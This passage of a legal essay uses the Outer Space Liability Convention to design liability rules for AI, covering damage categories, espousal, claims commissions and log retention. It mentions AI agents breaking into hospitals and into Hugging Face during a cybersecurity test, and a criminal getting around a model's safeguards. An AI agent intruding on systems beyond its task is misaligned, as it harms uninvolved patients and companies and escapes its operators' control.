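Wedenig (2025), in *The Liability of the Launching State Under the Outer Space Treaty*, considers amendments and new treaties, but also argues that highly advanced AI could amount to a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspending or ending a treaty. This test is very hard to meet. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a dam treaty, even though communism had ended and environmental knowledge had advanced. Ending the Liability Convention would also remove the rule for damage on the ground, which works whether or not AI is involved.

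Li would change the rule for damage on the ground as well. Under his proposal, a launching state would be absolutely liable for such damage by an AI-controlled object only if the object's AI had not been properly certified. Otherwise the victim would have to show that the system had breached a standard of care. Li argues that launching states no longer fully control such objects and that victims can now find more information about accidents. He would keep the present rule until widely accepted certification standards exist.

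This proposal gives up too much. A state that lets an autonomous satellite fly over other countries has chosen to accept less control on behalf of people underneath who had no say. Li also says that AI decisions can be hard to decipher, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that victims can now manage the burden of proof. A farmer could not learn from public reports about rocket failures why a neural network chose the wrong re-entry path. Ioana Bratu and two co-authors, whom Li quotes, concluded in 2021 that absolute liability on the ground posed no particular difficulty, however autonomous the satellite was.

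### Bystanders and operators of AI systems

An AI treaty could also combine liability without fault and liability for fault, but it could not separate them by altitude. The division proposed here, which is original analysis, depends on what the AI system damaged and whether the victim was taking part in its operation.

| Who suffers the loss | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and hospitals in State E | Absolute liability | They did not choose the agent or know about it |
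| The contractor in State D who ran the agent | No claim under the treaty | The contractor took part in its operation |
| A foreign AI developer whose running model or training run is damaged | Fault liability | It creates similar risks and can protect itself |
| The same developer, if the damage is to its offices or payroll | Absolute liability | This property has no part in creating the risk |

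Patients are the clearest bystanders because they do not choose the software that handles their laboratory results. If the hospital had bought the agent and run it itself, the hospital would be a participant and could not claim for its own losses, but State E could still claim for injured patients.

The contractor is like the foreign engineer whom Article VII excludes. It chose the agent, gave it a task and expected to profit. If the agent deletes the contractor's own files, the contractor can rely on its contract with the company or on ordinary consumer and product law. This exclusion should apply only to people who knowingly run an agent, so somebody who merely receives an email from one is still a bystander.

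The defence of gross negligence would probably fail in the hospital example, because the agent got in with a shared password, which is poor practice but very common. The defence might succeed if the hospital had ignored specific warnings about the password for a year. If a commission blamed that failure for 20% of the $30 million loss, the host state would owe $24 million. The treaty should reduce only the hospital's share of the claim, not compensation for patients who had nothing to do with the password. Article VI does not draw this distinction clearly.

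A rule like Article IV would help when two agents cause damage together. Suppose an agent from one developer keeps changing a hospital's supply orders and an agent from another keeps changing them back, until the ordering system fails. Either agent might have been harmless alone. State E could claim full compensation from either host state, and the host states would then argue about fault between themselves. If neither could show what the other's developer had done wrong, each would pay half.

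The fault rule between developers should also account for the problem raised by Cosmos 2251, a dead satellite whose owner could argue that only the other side could have prevented the collision. If a company leaves an agent running on the internet with no way to stop it, a commission should be able to treat that decision as fault. Otherwise the company could make the same argument after an accident.

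### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies are American, so an AI treaty with a rule like Article VII would not apply between them, and Hugging Face would have to seek any compensation from OpenAI under American law. This is less of a problem than it would be for an accident in orbit, because the harm happened in a sovereign state's territory. But a foreign company that lost data in the same break-in could ask its own government to bring a claim under the treaty.

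The incident is still a useful test of the division if we imagine that Hugging Face is a French company. It had no part in the test and no control over OpenAI's agents, so France should be able to claim for damage to the company's ordinary servers and records without proving fault. This should hold even though Hugging Face might look like a participant because its whole business is AI and it has more technical knowledge than a hospital. An exception for the whole AI industry would leave a small AI company worse protected than a large bank, even if both suffered the same break-in.

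The fault standard would apply if the agents had damaged a model that Hugging Face was running or training, and the model was powerful enough for the treaty to cover. France would have to examine how OpenAI had isolated the test and monitored the agents, and the United States could ask whether Hugging Face had left a known weakness unfixed. The result would depend heavily on OpenAI's records, so the developer's host state should have to produce them. If it does not, a commission should be free to assume that they would have shown fault.

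### Deliberate misuse by a third party

The hardest case is when a stranger uses the model as a weapon. Suppose a criminal in State D rents the model under a false name, gets around its safeguards and has the agent lock the hospitals' computers for ransom. Suppose also that the company followed the best practice of the time and its government supervised it properly.

The Liability Convention has no exception for this case, just as it has none for a stolen satellite. Perry notes that a launching state remains liable even if an outsider only interferes with its satellite's operation. The defence in Article VI might fail even if the criminal came from State E, because State E would be claiming on behalf of its hospitals, not the criminal. If the AI treaty copied these rules, States A and B would have to pay.

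The best argument for this result is that the patients are as innocent as when the agent caused the damage by mistake. State E may never find the criminal, or may find one with no money. The host state, unlike the patients, can require the company to check customers' identities and to stop agents that start breaking into networks. A defence of misuse would also be easy to raise in ordinary accidents. In the original example, State A could say that the contractor had misused the agent by giving it vague instructions and too much access, and State E would have to argue about fault after all.

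The argument against liability without fault is that the wrong party pays. Perry objects that liability without culpability is unfair and can discourage useful activity too much, yet may not deter the real wrongdoer at all. Governments do not normally compensate foreigners when a criminal uses an exported car or phone. There could also be many more cases with AI, because hijacking a satellite is rare and difficult, while anyone with an account can try to misuse a model. A hostile government could even attack a neighbour with a rival country's model and leave the rival liable for the damage.

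Perry mentions that "justice and equity" in Article XII of the existing Convention could be read as excusing a state whose own conduct did not cause the damage. But this reading would excuse the launching state in exactly the cases where a victim has nobody else to claim from.

The main treaty on oil spills from tankers, by contrast, exempts a shipowner from paying if a third party caused all of the damage on purpose. This exception is fairer to the owner, and in many countries victims can still claim from an international fund financed by companies that receive oil. An AI treaty with the same exception but no fund would leave the hospitals uncompensated.

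Without such a fund, the host state should be absolutely liable when the AI system carried out the attack itself, with a right to recover the money from the criminal and from any state that directed the attack. The host state should not be liable under the treaty when a person used the model for advice and then did the damage by other means. The two cases will sometimes be hard to tell apart, for example when a model writes a virus that a person releases. But this rule would limit the host state's liability mostly to cases in which the company could have watched the agent and stopped it.

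Open weights do not fit this reasoning well, because nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer. The host state's last chance to prevent misuse comes before the developer publishes the weights. That is a reason to supervise the release strictly, but a weak reason to exempt the state from liability afterwards. If the treaty covered misuse of a model on the developer's servers but not of one that anyone could download, a government could reduce its liability by encouraging developers to give up control of their models.

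## Which losses can be claimed

A victim state can identify the right launching state and still recover little, because the Liability Convention does not cover every kind of loss.

### The list in Article I(a) and the promise in Article XII

Article I(a) of the Liability Convention lists the harms that count as damage: death, injury, other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property. The property may belong to a state, a person, a company or an intergovernmental organisation. Schwartz and Berlin point out that the article uses "means" rather than "includes", so nothing outside the list counts.

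Article XII governs the amount. Compensation must restore the victim "to the condition which would have existed if the damage had not occurred".

The two articles can lead to different awards. Suppose a rocket part destroys a baker's oven in Lyon. A new oven costs €40,000, and the baker loses €10,000 in sales while waiting for it. Article I(a) does not list lost sales, so a strict reader would award €40,000. But the other article calls for restoring the baker to the condition that would have existed without the accident, which suggests €50,000.

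One way to reconcile the articles is to use the list to decide who can claim and Article XII to decide how much they can recover. The baker can claim because the debris destroyed property, and the lost sales then count as part of the restoration. A café next door that lost customers only because the police closed the street gets nothing, since the debris did not damage anything there.

No Claims Commission has ever decided how broadly to define "damage". In *Interpreting “Damage Caused by Space Objects” under the 1972 Liability Convention*, Carpanelli and Cohen (2013) applied the standard rules for interpreting treaties and found that the ordinary meaning of the words supports a narrow definition, while the aim of protecting innocent victims supports a broad one.

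They also cite national laws as evidence for the broad reading. Brazil's launch regulation, for example, nearly copies Article I(a) but adds environmental damage. This is weak evidence, because a government may demand more from its own companies than it owes to other governments. Brazil may even have added environmental damage because it thought the treaty's definition left it out.

### Indirect loss and lost profit

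The negotiators could not agree whether to mention indirect damage, and in 1968 they dropped the question and left it to the ordinary rules of causation. Later writers have therefore argued about the words "caused by". Carl Christol thought the phrase covered both a direct hit and its consequences, while Stephen Gorove thought it could exclude losses that did not result directly and immediately from the accident.

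American officials took a position between the two. Before the Skylab space station fell in 1979, a legislator asked NASA's general counsel, Neil Hosenball, what would happen if a piece hit a car and the car swerved and injured him. Hosenball said he would pay if Skylab was the "proximate cause", meaning a cause close enough to the injury for the law to count it. In 1971, the American delegate had told the UN's Legal Subcommittee that the Convention did not cover losses with only a "hypothetical causal connection" to a space activity. The two statements are compatible, because a causal chain can have several links and still be real and foreseeable.

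Carpanelli and Cohen note that full restoration normally includes lost profit, the income the victim would have earned. In the *Chorzów Factory* case (1928), the Permanent Court of International Justice excluded only damage that was "contingent and indeterminate". Under that test, a baker with steady sales could probably claim the income lost from them, but not the profits of a second shop the baker had only hoped to open.

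Lost profit that follows from damage to the claimant's own property seems recoverable under the Convention, though a launching state could reasonably dispute it. The main argument against recovery comes from Tanja Zwaan and Walter de Vries, who observed that the 1988 agreement on the International Space Station expressly mentions lost profits and indirect damage, which implies that the Convention does not cover them by itself. But lawyers often spell out a point just to prevent an argument about it, so the express mention may not mean that the Convention excludes these losses.

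### Anxiety, pain and suffering

Most Western commentators think the phrase "other impairment of health" covers at least some mental harm. Gorove relied on the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Ronald Alexander argued that "personal injury" already covers physical harm, so the other impairments must be emotional or mental.

A 1972 US Senate staff report took a narrower view and excluded psychic injury without physical contact. Foster required harm to the victim's health, but not contact. Under this test, a farmer who developed a psychiatric illness after debris landed nearby could claim, but one who was merely upset could not.

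Schwartz and Berlin thought that mild anxiety shared by a whole population might deserve only a token sum under general international law. The Convention seems to exclude even that, because its purpose is to make good a loss. They suggested that Canada could instead treat the anxiety as a harm that the clean-up reduced, and claim the cost of the clean-up without having to value the anxiety itself.

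### Harm without physical contact

A satellite can also cause losses without hitting anything, for example if a faulty navigation signal sends a cargo ship onto rocks. The secretariat of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works on private law, concluded in 2010 that the Convention would not apply to such losses because it requires a physical collision.

P. Rodríguez-Contreras Pérez relied on the operating agreement of INTELSAT, a satellite communications organisation, to argue the opposite. Its members had waived claims against one another for faulty service, and according to this argument they would not have needed a waiver if no such claims existed. But people often waive claims they think are doubtful, so the waiver is weak evidence.

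Satellite broadcasts and images raise a similar problem. David Fisher argued that the Convention would cover damage from a television satellite crashing to Earth, but not damage to someone's reputation from a programme it transmitted. Gorove thought harm from satellite images came from the people who used the data, not from the satellite. Carpanelli and Cohen think the Convention arguably covers harm from broadcasts and faulty signals, but would prefer to amend it to include them expressly.

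Fisher is probably right that the present text does not cover reputation, which is neither health nor property. The ship is a harder case because its broken hull is plainly damaged property and Article II does not require a collision.

### How contaminated land became damaged property

In its claim over Cosmos 954, Canada treated contaminated land as damaged property because the land was "unfit for use". In JAXA's text of the Statement of Claim, Canada described the search and clean-up as mitigation, meaning reasonable steps to stop a loss from growing. It argued that both international law and its own law required it to take such steps. It said it had claimed only costs that were reasonable, closely caused by the crash and calculable with reasonable certainty.

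Schwartz and Berlin defended this approach by arguing that land is damaged when it becomes less suitable for the purposes people value it for. Rain caused by a neighbouring state's weather experiment, for example, may help a rice field but flood a building site. Radioactive particles can also make land useless for farming without leaving a mark on it.

Schwartz and Berlin argued that uncertainty could also damage land. In their hypothetical case, an army strays across a border during an exercise and lays mines, but cannot say how many or where. The neighbouring state searches the whole area and finds only a few. They would let that state recover the full cost of the search, even if it found none, because nobody could safely use any of the land until the search was over.

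Haanappel objected that the Convention does not cover the cost of preventing damage. Schwartz and Berlin replied that a homeowner can recover the cost of putting out a fire in the house, and they thought it would be perverse to refuse the cost of a trench that stopped the fire before it reached the house. On Haanappel's approach, a commission would also have to separate the money Canada spent on reducing existing contamination from the money it spent on preventing later injuries.

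The trench example makes sense as policy, since victims should have a reason to prevent losses. But it is harder to fit into Article II, which makes a state liable for "damage caused by its space object". The argument that the land had already become less useful fits the text better, provided the claimant state had good reason to fear that the debris was dangerous. Canada had good reason, because some fragments were radioactive enough to kill.

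Schwartz and Berlin also accepted that a state could not recover the annual cost of a permanent team on standby for falling satellites, or demand a clean-up that cost unreasonably more than leaving the debris where it was.

International law has since come to allow broader compensation for environmental damage on a state's own territory. In 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $120,000 for environmental goods and services lost in a damaged wetland, as well as restoration costs and other expenses. Nicaragua had broken international law, so the case did not concern liability without fault. But compensation under Article XII is set by reference to international law, so a claimant could still rely on the judgment to support the amount claimed.

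### What the 1992 nuclear principles add

In 1992, the UN General Assembly dealt with clean-up costs directly. Principle 9(3) of its *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* provides that compensation includes "duly substantiated expenses for search, recovery and clean-up operations", as well as the cost of help from third parties. If the United States had billed Canada for its help in 1978, a rule like this would have let Canada pass the cost on to the Soviet Union.

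The principle does not expressly limit claims to incremental costs. But Principle 9(2) repeats the restoration test from Article XII, which weighs against a claim for soldiers' ordinary wages because the claimant state would have paid them without the accident. In the Costa Rica case, the Court also held that a state cannot generally recover the regular salaries of its officials, although it may recover the cost of extra staff.

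The General Assembly adopted the principles without a vote, as a 1993 reprint by the American Society of International Law notes. They are not a treaty and do not bind states. Carpanelli and Cohen argue that they still count as a later agreement among the Convention's parties about its meaning, and an interpreter must take such an agreement into account.

The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on treaty interpretation partly support treating Principle 9 as an agreement on how to interpret the Liability Convention. Under these conclusions, such an agreement need not be legally binding, but the parties must know of the shared interpretation and accept it. Principle 9 refers to the Convention by name, and no state insisted on a vote. But a government may let a resolution pass precisely because it creates no obligation, and Principle 9(3) begins with the words "For the purposes of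 this principle", which may limit it to Principle 9 itself.

A commission could reasonably use Principle 9(3) to settle doubt about whether the Convention covers clean-up costs, but it could not use the principle to award a loss the Convention clearly excludes.

The principles also apply only to nuclear sources that generate electricity on board space objects and are broadly comparable to those in use in 1992. If toxic rocket fuel poisoned a field, the launching state could argue that governments had chosen to cover only nuclear accidents. The claimant should still be able to rely on Canada's original argument, because toxic fuel can make land unfit for use, as radiation can.

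### The high seas and the Moon

NASA plans to bring the International Space Station down over a remote part of the Pacific in the early 2030s. The station weighs more than 400 tonnes, and some large pieces will probably survive the fall. If one hit a Chilean fishing boat, the Convention would apply as it does on land, because the sea is part of the Earth's surface and the boat is property.

The gap appears if the pieces pollute the seabed outside any state's waters. Nobody owns that seabed, so on a literal reading nobody has suffered damage to property. A fishing company that caught less would have lost income but not property, because it does not own the fish until it catches them.

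A state may still be able to claim for harm that starts outside its territory if the harm reaches it. Schwartz and Berlin thought that if satellite debris fell in international waters near Canada, Canada could recover the cost of keeping it away from the coast. Carpanelli and Cohen cite a UN working group on the environmental damage from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The group concluded that a state may be able to claim when damage beyond its borders leads to damage to its own environment.

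Carpanelli and Cohen go further, suggesting that severe damage to a global commons could itself be grounds for compensation. They rely partly on Article XXI, under which states must consider offering help when damage from a space object threatens many lives or seriously disrupts living conditions. But that article concerns emergency assistance and does not identify who could claim compensation for damage to an ocean that belongs to nobody.

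The same problem is becoming relevant on the Moon. The American government said in January 2026 that it aimed to have a nuclear reactor there by 2030. Yunus Emre Bakiler and Güneş Ünüvar report the plan in *Nuclear Liability Beyond Earth* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, and imagine an accident that damages a nearby rover, injures its occupants and eventually causes harm on Earth. They argue that existing treaties do not settle the question of liability conclusively.

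Under the Convention, the state that launched the reactor would be liable for the damage on Earth even if it was not at fault. But the rover is itself a space object, so its state would have to prove fault.

An astronaut walking beside the rover might receive no compensation. *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites, states that away from the Earth's surface the Convention covers only aircraft, space objects, and people or property on board. Carpanelli and Cohen regard this as a gap, although they note that an American delegate in 1968 seemed to assume that scientists on the lunar surface could recover if they proved fault.

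Contaminated ground around the reactor would be even harder to include. The Outer Space Treaty prohibits states from claiming parts of the Moon as territory, so a state that had planned to build there could not say that its territory had become unfit for use. The 1992 principles might not help either, because they allow reactors on interplanetary missions and in certain orbits but do not mention reactors on the lunar surface.

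### Sorting AI harm by the treaty's categories

No known treaty applies the Convention's definition of damage to AI. The classification below is original analysis and assumes that an AI treaty copies Article I(a) unchanged.

| Harm caused by an AI agent or model | Would it count as damage? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to patients | Yes | Showing that the computer failure caused the injury |
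| Disabled computers | Probably | The hardware may be intact |
| Corrupted or deleted data | Uncertain | Data may not be property |
| Copied records | Usually not | The owner still has the records |
| Falling share prices | Usually not | Investors lose value but keep their shares |
| Mass deception | Only if it leads to injury or loss of property | People's own decisions contribute to the harm |

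**Disabled computers** resemble contaminated land because both are physically intact but unfit for use. Carpanelli and Cohen cite an American insurance definition of property damage that includes the loss of use of an undamaged object. Other lawyers might disagree. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to international law in cyberspace, reports that on a similar question about armed conflict, most of its experts considered a loss of function to be damage if the repair required new physical parts. An AI treaty should therefore expressly mention loss of function.

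State E could use the minefield example to support its claim for investigation costs. Suppose the agent gets into one hospital computer and engineers have to check 1,000 others, of which 990 turn out to be clean. If there was good reason to suspect all of them, State E should recover the cost of checking all 1,000.

**Corrupted data** is less clearly damage to property, because the disks holding it may still work. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that the word "property" alone might not cover data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes. An AI treaty should include such data, since otherwise a hospital could not claim for deleted test results.

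**Copied records** are not lost, because the hospital still has them. A patient who became mentally ill after an AI agent published a diagnosis might have a claim for impaired health, but one who was only embarrassed would not. Gorove's argument about satellite images would be weaker here, because a person decides how to use a satellite image, whereas an AI agent might copy a medical file and publish it with no further human involvement.

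**Market losses** would usually fall outside the definition. If an agent places thousands of mistaken orders and share prices fall for an hour, some investors lose money while others buy cheaply and gain. The result should be different if the agent transfers $2 million out of a hospital's bank account, because the hospital has lost property even though nothing is broken.

**Mass deception** is similar to a harmful satellite broadcast. If a model sends false messages about a chemical leak and people are hurt while fleeing, State E could claim for their injuries. It would have to show that the messages caused the panic. Hosenball's answer about the swerving car suggests that a foreseeable reaction should not automatically break the causal link. If the messages instead persuaded people not to vote, State E would have no claim under this definition, however serious the effect on the election.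 Other rules of international law might still give it a claim if a foreign government had organised the campaign.

### Pricing the hospital example

The following example replaces the $30 million repair bill used earlier with a fuller set of invented losses, to show how the definition changes the amount. Suppose State E and its hospitals spend $50 million on the response, including $30 million for salaries and equipment they would have paid for anyway. Injured patients lose $15 million, and the hospitals lose $25 million in income from cancelled appointments and operations. The total is $90 million.

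Under Canada's method, State E would exclude the $30 million of ordinary spending and claim only the $20 million in incremental response costs. With the patients' $15 million, it could clearly claim $35 million, provided disabled computers count as damaged property. The $25 million in lost income would be open to dispute.

| Definition used | Response costs ($m) | Patients ($m) | Lost income ($m) | Total ($m) |
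|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries only | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Canada's method | 20 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Canada's method with lost income | 20 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| All response costs, without lost income | 50 | 15 | 0 | 65 |
| All losses | 50 | 15 | 25 | 90 |

The same attack could therefore cost the host state from $15 million to $90 million. The lowest figure assumes that intact computers are not damaged property and that State E cannot recover the cost of preventing injuries. If State E could recover that cost, and the hospitals had spent $8 million of the $20 million moving patients to safety, the total would rise from $15 million to $23 million.

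State E should be able to claim for overtime, temporary staff and any important work it had to pay someone else to do. It might argue for the full response bill because it lost its engineers' normal work for four days. That loss is real, but its value is not necessarily equal to their wages, which State E would have paid anyway.

Lost income needs adjusting too. If the hospitals perform some of the cancelled operations the following month and earn $10 million from them, their lost income falls from $25 million to $15 million. The total under Canada's method, with lost income included, would then be $50 million. Paying the original $60 million would leave the hospitals better off than if the attack had never happened.

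An AI treaty should allow claims for lost income when the loss results from damage to the claimant's own computers or data, but not when the claimant only does business with someone whose systems failed. The hospitals could then claim for cancelled operations, but a laundry that had fewer sheets to wash could not. This would be hard on the laundry, but without a limit like this, State E could also claim for the laundry's suppliers, and for their suppliers.

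## How a claim is presented and decided

Articles VIII to XX of the Liability Convention set out how a government that has suffered a recoverable loss can claim compensation from another government. The procedure begins with a diplomatic note and can end with a decision by a three-member Claims Commission, though no claim has ever gone that far.

### Who may claim, and in what order

A person injured by a falling rocket stage cannot bring a claim under the Convention. A government has to take up the injury as its own claim against the launching state, a practice called espousal. Traditionally only the victim's state of nationality can do this, but Article VIII lets two other states present the claim if it does not.

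Suppose part of a Japanese rocket injures a Spanish nurse who lives permanently in Ireland and is on holiday in Morocco. Spain may claim for her. If Spain has not claimed, Morocco may, because the injury happened on its territory. If neither has claimed or given notice that it intends to, Ireland may claim because she is a permanent resident there.

Pedrazzi expects these extra options to have little practical effect, and the wording makes them awkward to use. Article VIII does not specify how long Morocco must wait for Spain, although both face the same deadline. Read literally, Article VIII would also prevent Ireland from presenting a claim if Spain gave notice of one and then did nothing.

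In the hospital example, a patient visiting from State F would first have to rely on State F to present a claim. But State E would have the medical records and would already be claiming for everyone else. An AI treaty could let State E claim for all the patients unless State F objected within, say, three months.

### Presenting the claim on time

The claimant state presents its claim through diplomatic channels. If it has no diplomatic relations with the launching state, it can ask another state to act for it, or go through the UN Secretary-General if both states are UN members. Turkey has tried to limit these options. In 2007 it declared that it would apply the Convention only to parties with which it has diplomatic relations, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

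The claimant has one year to present its claim, counted from the damage or from identifying the liable state. If it learns of these facts late, the year starts when it learns of them, or when a reasonably diligent government would have. It must meet this deadline even if it does not yet know the full extent of the damage, but it can revise the claim until a year after the full extent becomes known. The right to revise is useful for radiation, which can make people ill long after an accident.

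### Local courts and double claims

Normally a government can bring a claim for one of its nationals only after that person has sought a remedy in the courts of the state accused of causing the harm. Article XI removes this requirement, so Spain could claim at once, without the nurse first suing in a Japanese court.

She could still sue in Japan, but Spain could not present a Convention claim for the same injury while her case continued. This helps prevent double payment, but it could also work against her, because the Convention does not pause the one-year limit during a lawsuit. If she lost in Tokyo after two years, Spain would probably be too late to present a claim.

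Article XI also bars a Convention claim for damage that is already the subject of a claim under another international agreement. Schwartz and Berlin thought the policy behind it went further, requiring a state to use the Convention's procedure exclusively or not at all. In their view, Canada could not have taken the Soviet Union to the International Court of Justice during the negotiations, or after losing before a commission. But they thought Canada could add a claim under another space treaty to the same proceedings, because arguing about the same crash twice would be wasteful.

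Suppose the AI agent disabled five hospitals in State E, and one of them sued the developer in State A. State E could still claim for the other four. But the Convention's bar on duplicate claims does not mention lawsuits in the victim's own country. If all five hospitals won damages from the developer in State E's courts, State E might still be able to claim for the same losses. An AI treaty should deduct any money the hospitals had already received from State E's claim.

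### Forming a Claims Commission

If a year of negotiation produces no settlement, either side can request a Claims Commission. The year starts when the claimant notifies the launching state that it has submitted its documents. Canada could therefore have asked for a commission in late January 1980. The Soviet Union might have argued that the date was mid-March, because Canada had sent a further schedule of costs in March 1979.

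Each side appoints one member within two months of the request, and the two sides choose the chairman together. If they have not agreed after four months, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a chairman within another two months.

A government that refuses to appoint its member loses its nominee but cannot block the process, because the other side can then ask the chairman to hear the case alone. Several states on the same side share one appointment, so States A and B would have to agree on a member in time or leave the chairman to decide the case alone.

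The commission sets its own procedure and decides by majority whether the launching state owes anything and, if so, how much. It must give reasons and publish its award. The two sides split the costs unless the commission decides otherwise.

### When an award is binding

The award is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must "consider in good faith", a concession made to secure Soviet acceptance. Pedrazzi considers the settlement procedure the Convention's main flaw and calls it a reinforced form of conciliation, close to arbitration. A launching state could lawfully reject a non-binding award after considering it in good faith, but it would have to defend its refusal against a published decision.

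Canada tried to strengthen the procedure at the last moment. The UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1971), a committee report, records that on 8 November 1971 Canada proposed adding a paragraph to Article XIX. It would have let any party declare "at any time" that it would treat awards as binding towards other states that accepted the same obligation. Three days later, the sponsors of the resolution approving the Convention added a similar paragraph to the resolution, but theirs referred to declarations made "on becoming a Party". Canada then dropped its amendment. Several delegations said they would have preferred awards to be binding in every case.

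Canada hoped that many states would make the declaration. Verdragenbank lists ten that did: Greece and Ireland (1972), New Zealand (1974), Canada (1975), Sweden (1976), Denmark (1977), Austria (1980), the Netherlands (1981), Norway (1995) and Finland (2001). New Zealand's declaration does not require the other state to accept the same obligation.

The declarations make awards binding between fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of parties, because the ten states that made them form 45 pairs and the Convention's 100 parties form 4,950. The database lists no such declaration by the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Japan or the United Kingdom. States with busy launch sites have generally not made one, and the main exception is New Zealand, where Rocket Lab launches satellites.

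An optional declaration accepting awards as binding might work no better for AI than it has for space, because the states most likely to face claims would have the least reason to sign it. States without frontier developers could all sign and still have no binding procedure against the states that host those developers.

### Three and a half years

When the General Assembly approved the Convention, the astronaut Alan Shepard spoke for the United States. According to the UN General Assembly's *1998th Plenary Meeting* (1971), he said it should create a reasonable expectation of "prompt and fair compensation". The table shows how long a claim would take if each stage took the full time the Convention allows.

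| Stage | Time allowed | Running total | Cosmos 954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present the claim | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months, less a day |
| Negotiate | 12 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| Form a commission | About 6 months | 30 months | Not used |
| Decide the case | 12 months | 42 months | Not used |

The full procedure would take about three and a half years, or longer if the victim state was slow to discover the damage or the commission extended its own deadline. The Convention sets no general deadline for paying an award.

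Canada settled about 38 months after the crash. If it had requested a commission at the first opportunity, an award would have been due by about July 1981, less than four months after the settlement. Negotiation therefore saved little time, but Canada got a signed promise to pay instead of a recommendation.

### Why nobody asked for a commission

No known document explains why Canada and the Soviet Union never used their right to request a claims commission, but both had good reasons to avoid one.

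Canada could have won before a claims commission and still received nothing, because the Soviet Union had not agreed to be bound by the decision. Canada could also have lost on whether contaminated land counted as damaged property, and a public ruling against Canada would also have weakened later victims' claims.

An example with invented numbers shows why half the claim might have looked acceptable to Canada. If Canada thought it had a 70% chance of winning its full C$6.04 million, and an 80% chance that the Soviet Union would then pay, the claim was worth about C$3.4 million on average. Subtracting C$300,000 for its share of the commission's costs would leave C$3.1 million, close to the C$3 million it accepted. There is no evidence that Canadian officials made this calculation.

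Besides losing money, the Soviet Union could have faced awkward questions from a commission about a military reactor, and an award for clean-up costs would have set a clear precedent for later accidents. Such accidents were a real concern because the Soviet Union resumed launching the same type of satellite in April 1980 (Pietkiewicz, 2023, *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice*), between the first and second rounds of talks.

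The right to request a commission probably affected the bargaining. Talks began in February 1980, more than a year after Canada presented its claim but within weeks of the date when Canada could first request a commission. Goodwill probably does not explain the timing, since the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan and its relations with Western governments were getting worse. But the talks lasted more than a year, so the threat of a commission does not seem to have been very urgent.

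The Convention requires claimants to start with diplomacy, and a commission is available only if that fails. A negotiated settlement may therefore show that the procedure worked, just as many lawsuits settle because a trial is possible. Pietkiewicz goes too far when he presumes that "the provisions of the Liability Convention are dead" because the settlement names no legal basis and the two governments never formed a commission.

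### What individuals lose and gain

Individuals give up most of their control when a government takes up their claim. The government can decide not to claim, perhaps because it wants a trade agreement with the launching state. It can also leave out some of their losses or accept a low offer without asking them. Article XII bases compensation on what would restore the victim, but nothing in the Convention expressly requires the government to pass the money on.

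A final settlement can also affect people who do not yet know they have been harmed. If a resident of northern Canada had become ill in 1990 from Cosmos 954 debris, the Canadian government would probably have found it very difficult to reopen the settlement.

In return, victims avoid a lawsuit abroad. The nurse does not have to hire a Japanese lawyer, translate her medical records or work out which company made the faulty part. If she sued the foreign government in her own country instead, state immunity might block the case.

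Espousal is especially useful when many people suffer small losses. If the failure in State E cost 2,000 patients $5,000 each, few would sue in State A for that amount, but State E could bring one claim for the full $10 million and pay for a single investigation.

The best solution is probably to keep espousal but give victims more protection against their own government. In 2006 the International Law Commission recommended that governments seriously consider espousing claims for significant injuries, consult the victims where feasible, and pass on any compensation to them after reasonable deductions. An AI treaty could make these recommendations binding. It could also require a government to publish its reasons for refusing to claim, which would at least make it harder to abandon victims quietly.

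### Proving which AI model was involved

For AI, the hardest part of a claim may be tracing the harm to its source, which has to happen before the diplomatic note is sent. Space debris can carry a serial number, and governments track large objects in orbit, but a command that changes a hospital's settings looks much the same whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent sends it. The solution proposed here is original analysis.

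State E would have to connect records from several places. In the hospital example, they might look like this:

| Time | Who holds the record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | The developer | A particular version of the model sends instructions to the contractor's agent |
| 02:14:06 | The contractor in State D | The agent turns the instructions into a command |
| 02:14:07 | The hospital in State E | A command from the contractor's server changes the settings |

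The hospital's record identifies only a server in State D. The contractor's record may identify the developer, but the contractor could have deleted it or used models from several companies. The developer's record can confirm the model and its version. State E therefore needs evidence from two foreign companies, both of which may not want to provide it.

Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI itself, but a treaty should not depend on that kind of candour.

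### A duty to disclose the logs

The Liability Convention gave Canada no right to technical answers. According to Pietkiewicz, Canada's questions of 8 February 1978 covered the reactor's fuel composition and shielding, how widely debris might have spread, and whether the reactor resembled a known Soviet design. The Soviet Union gave its main answer on 31 May. The uranium remained detectable while Canada waited, but evidence of AI harm could be lost during a similar delay because a company might delete its logs within weeks.

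An AI treaty should therefore require host states to make developers keep basic records of what their agents do. These could include the model version, the customer's account, and each command the agent issued, with its time and destination. Developers would not need to keep every conversation, which would be expensive and bad for customers' privacy. Two years would be a reasonable minimum for keeping the records, because some intrusions go unnoticed for months.

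After a serious incident, State E could ask a suspected host state to preserve the relevant records within 24 hours, identify the model and account within 14 days, and provide the full logs and any relevant safety tests within 60 days. State E should first have to produce some evidence of a connection, such as traffic from an account with the developer. Otherwise governments could invent incidents to obtain a rival's commercial secrets.

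If the host state fails to produce records that its developer should have kept, the commission should presume that the developer's model was involved. The host state could rebut this with other evidence. Without this presumption, deleting the logs could be the best defence. The presumption should not apply if the developer lawfully deleted the records before anyone reported the incident.

This duty would be of little help with open-weight models running on someone else's computer, because the developer would have no logs of their use. State E would need State D's police to seize the computer, so State D should also have a duty to preserve and share evidence, even though it would not be liable as a host state.

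### Time limits for AI claims

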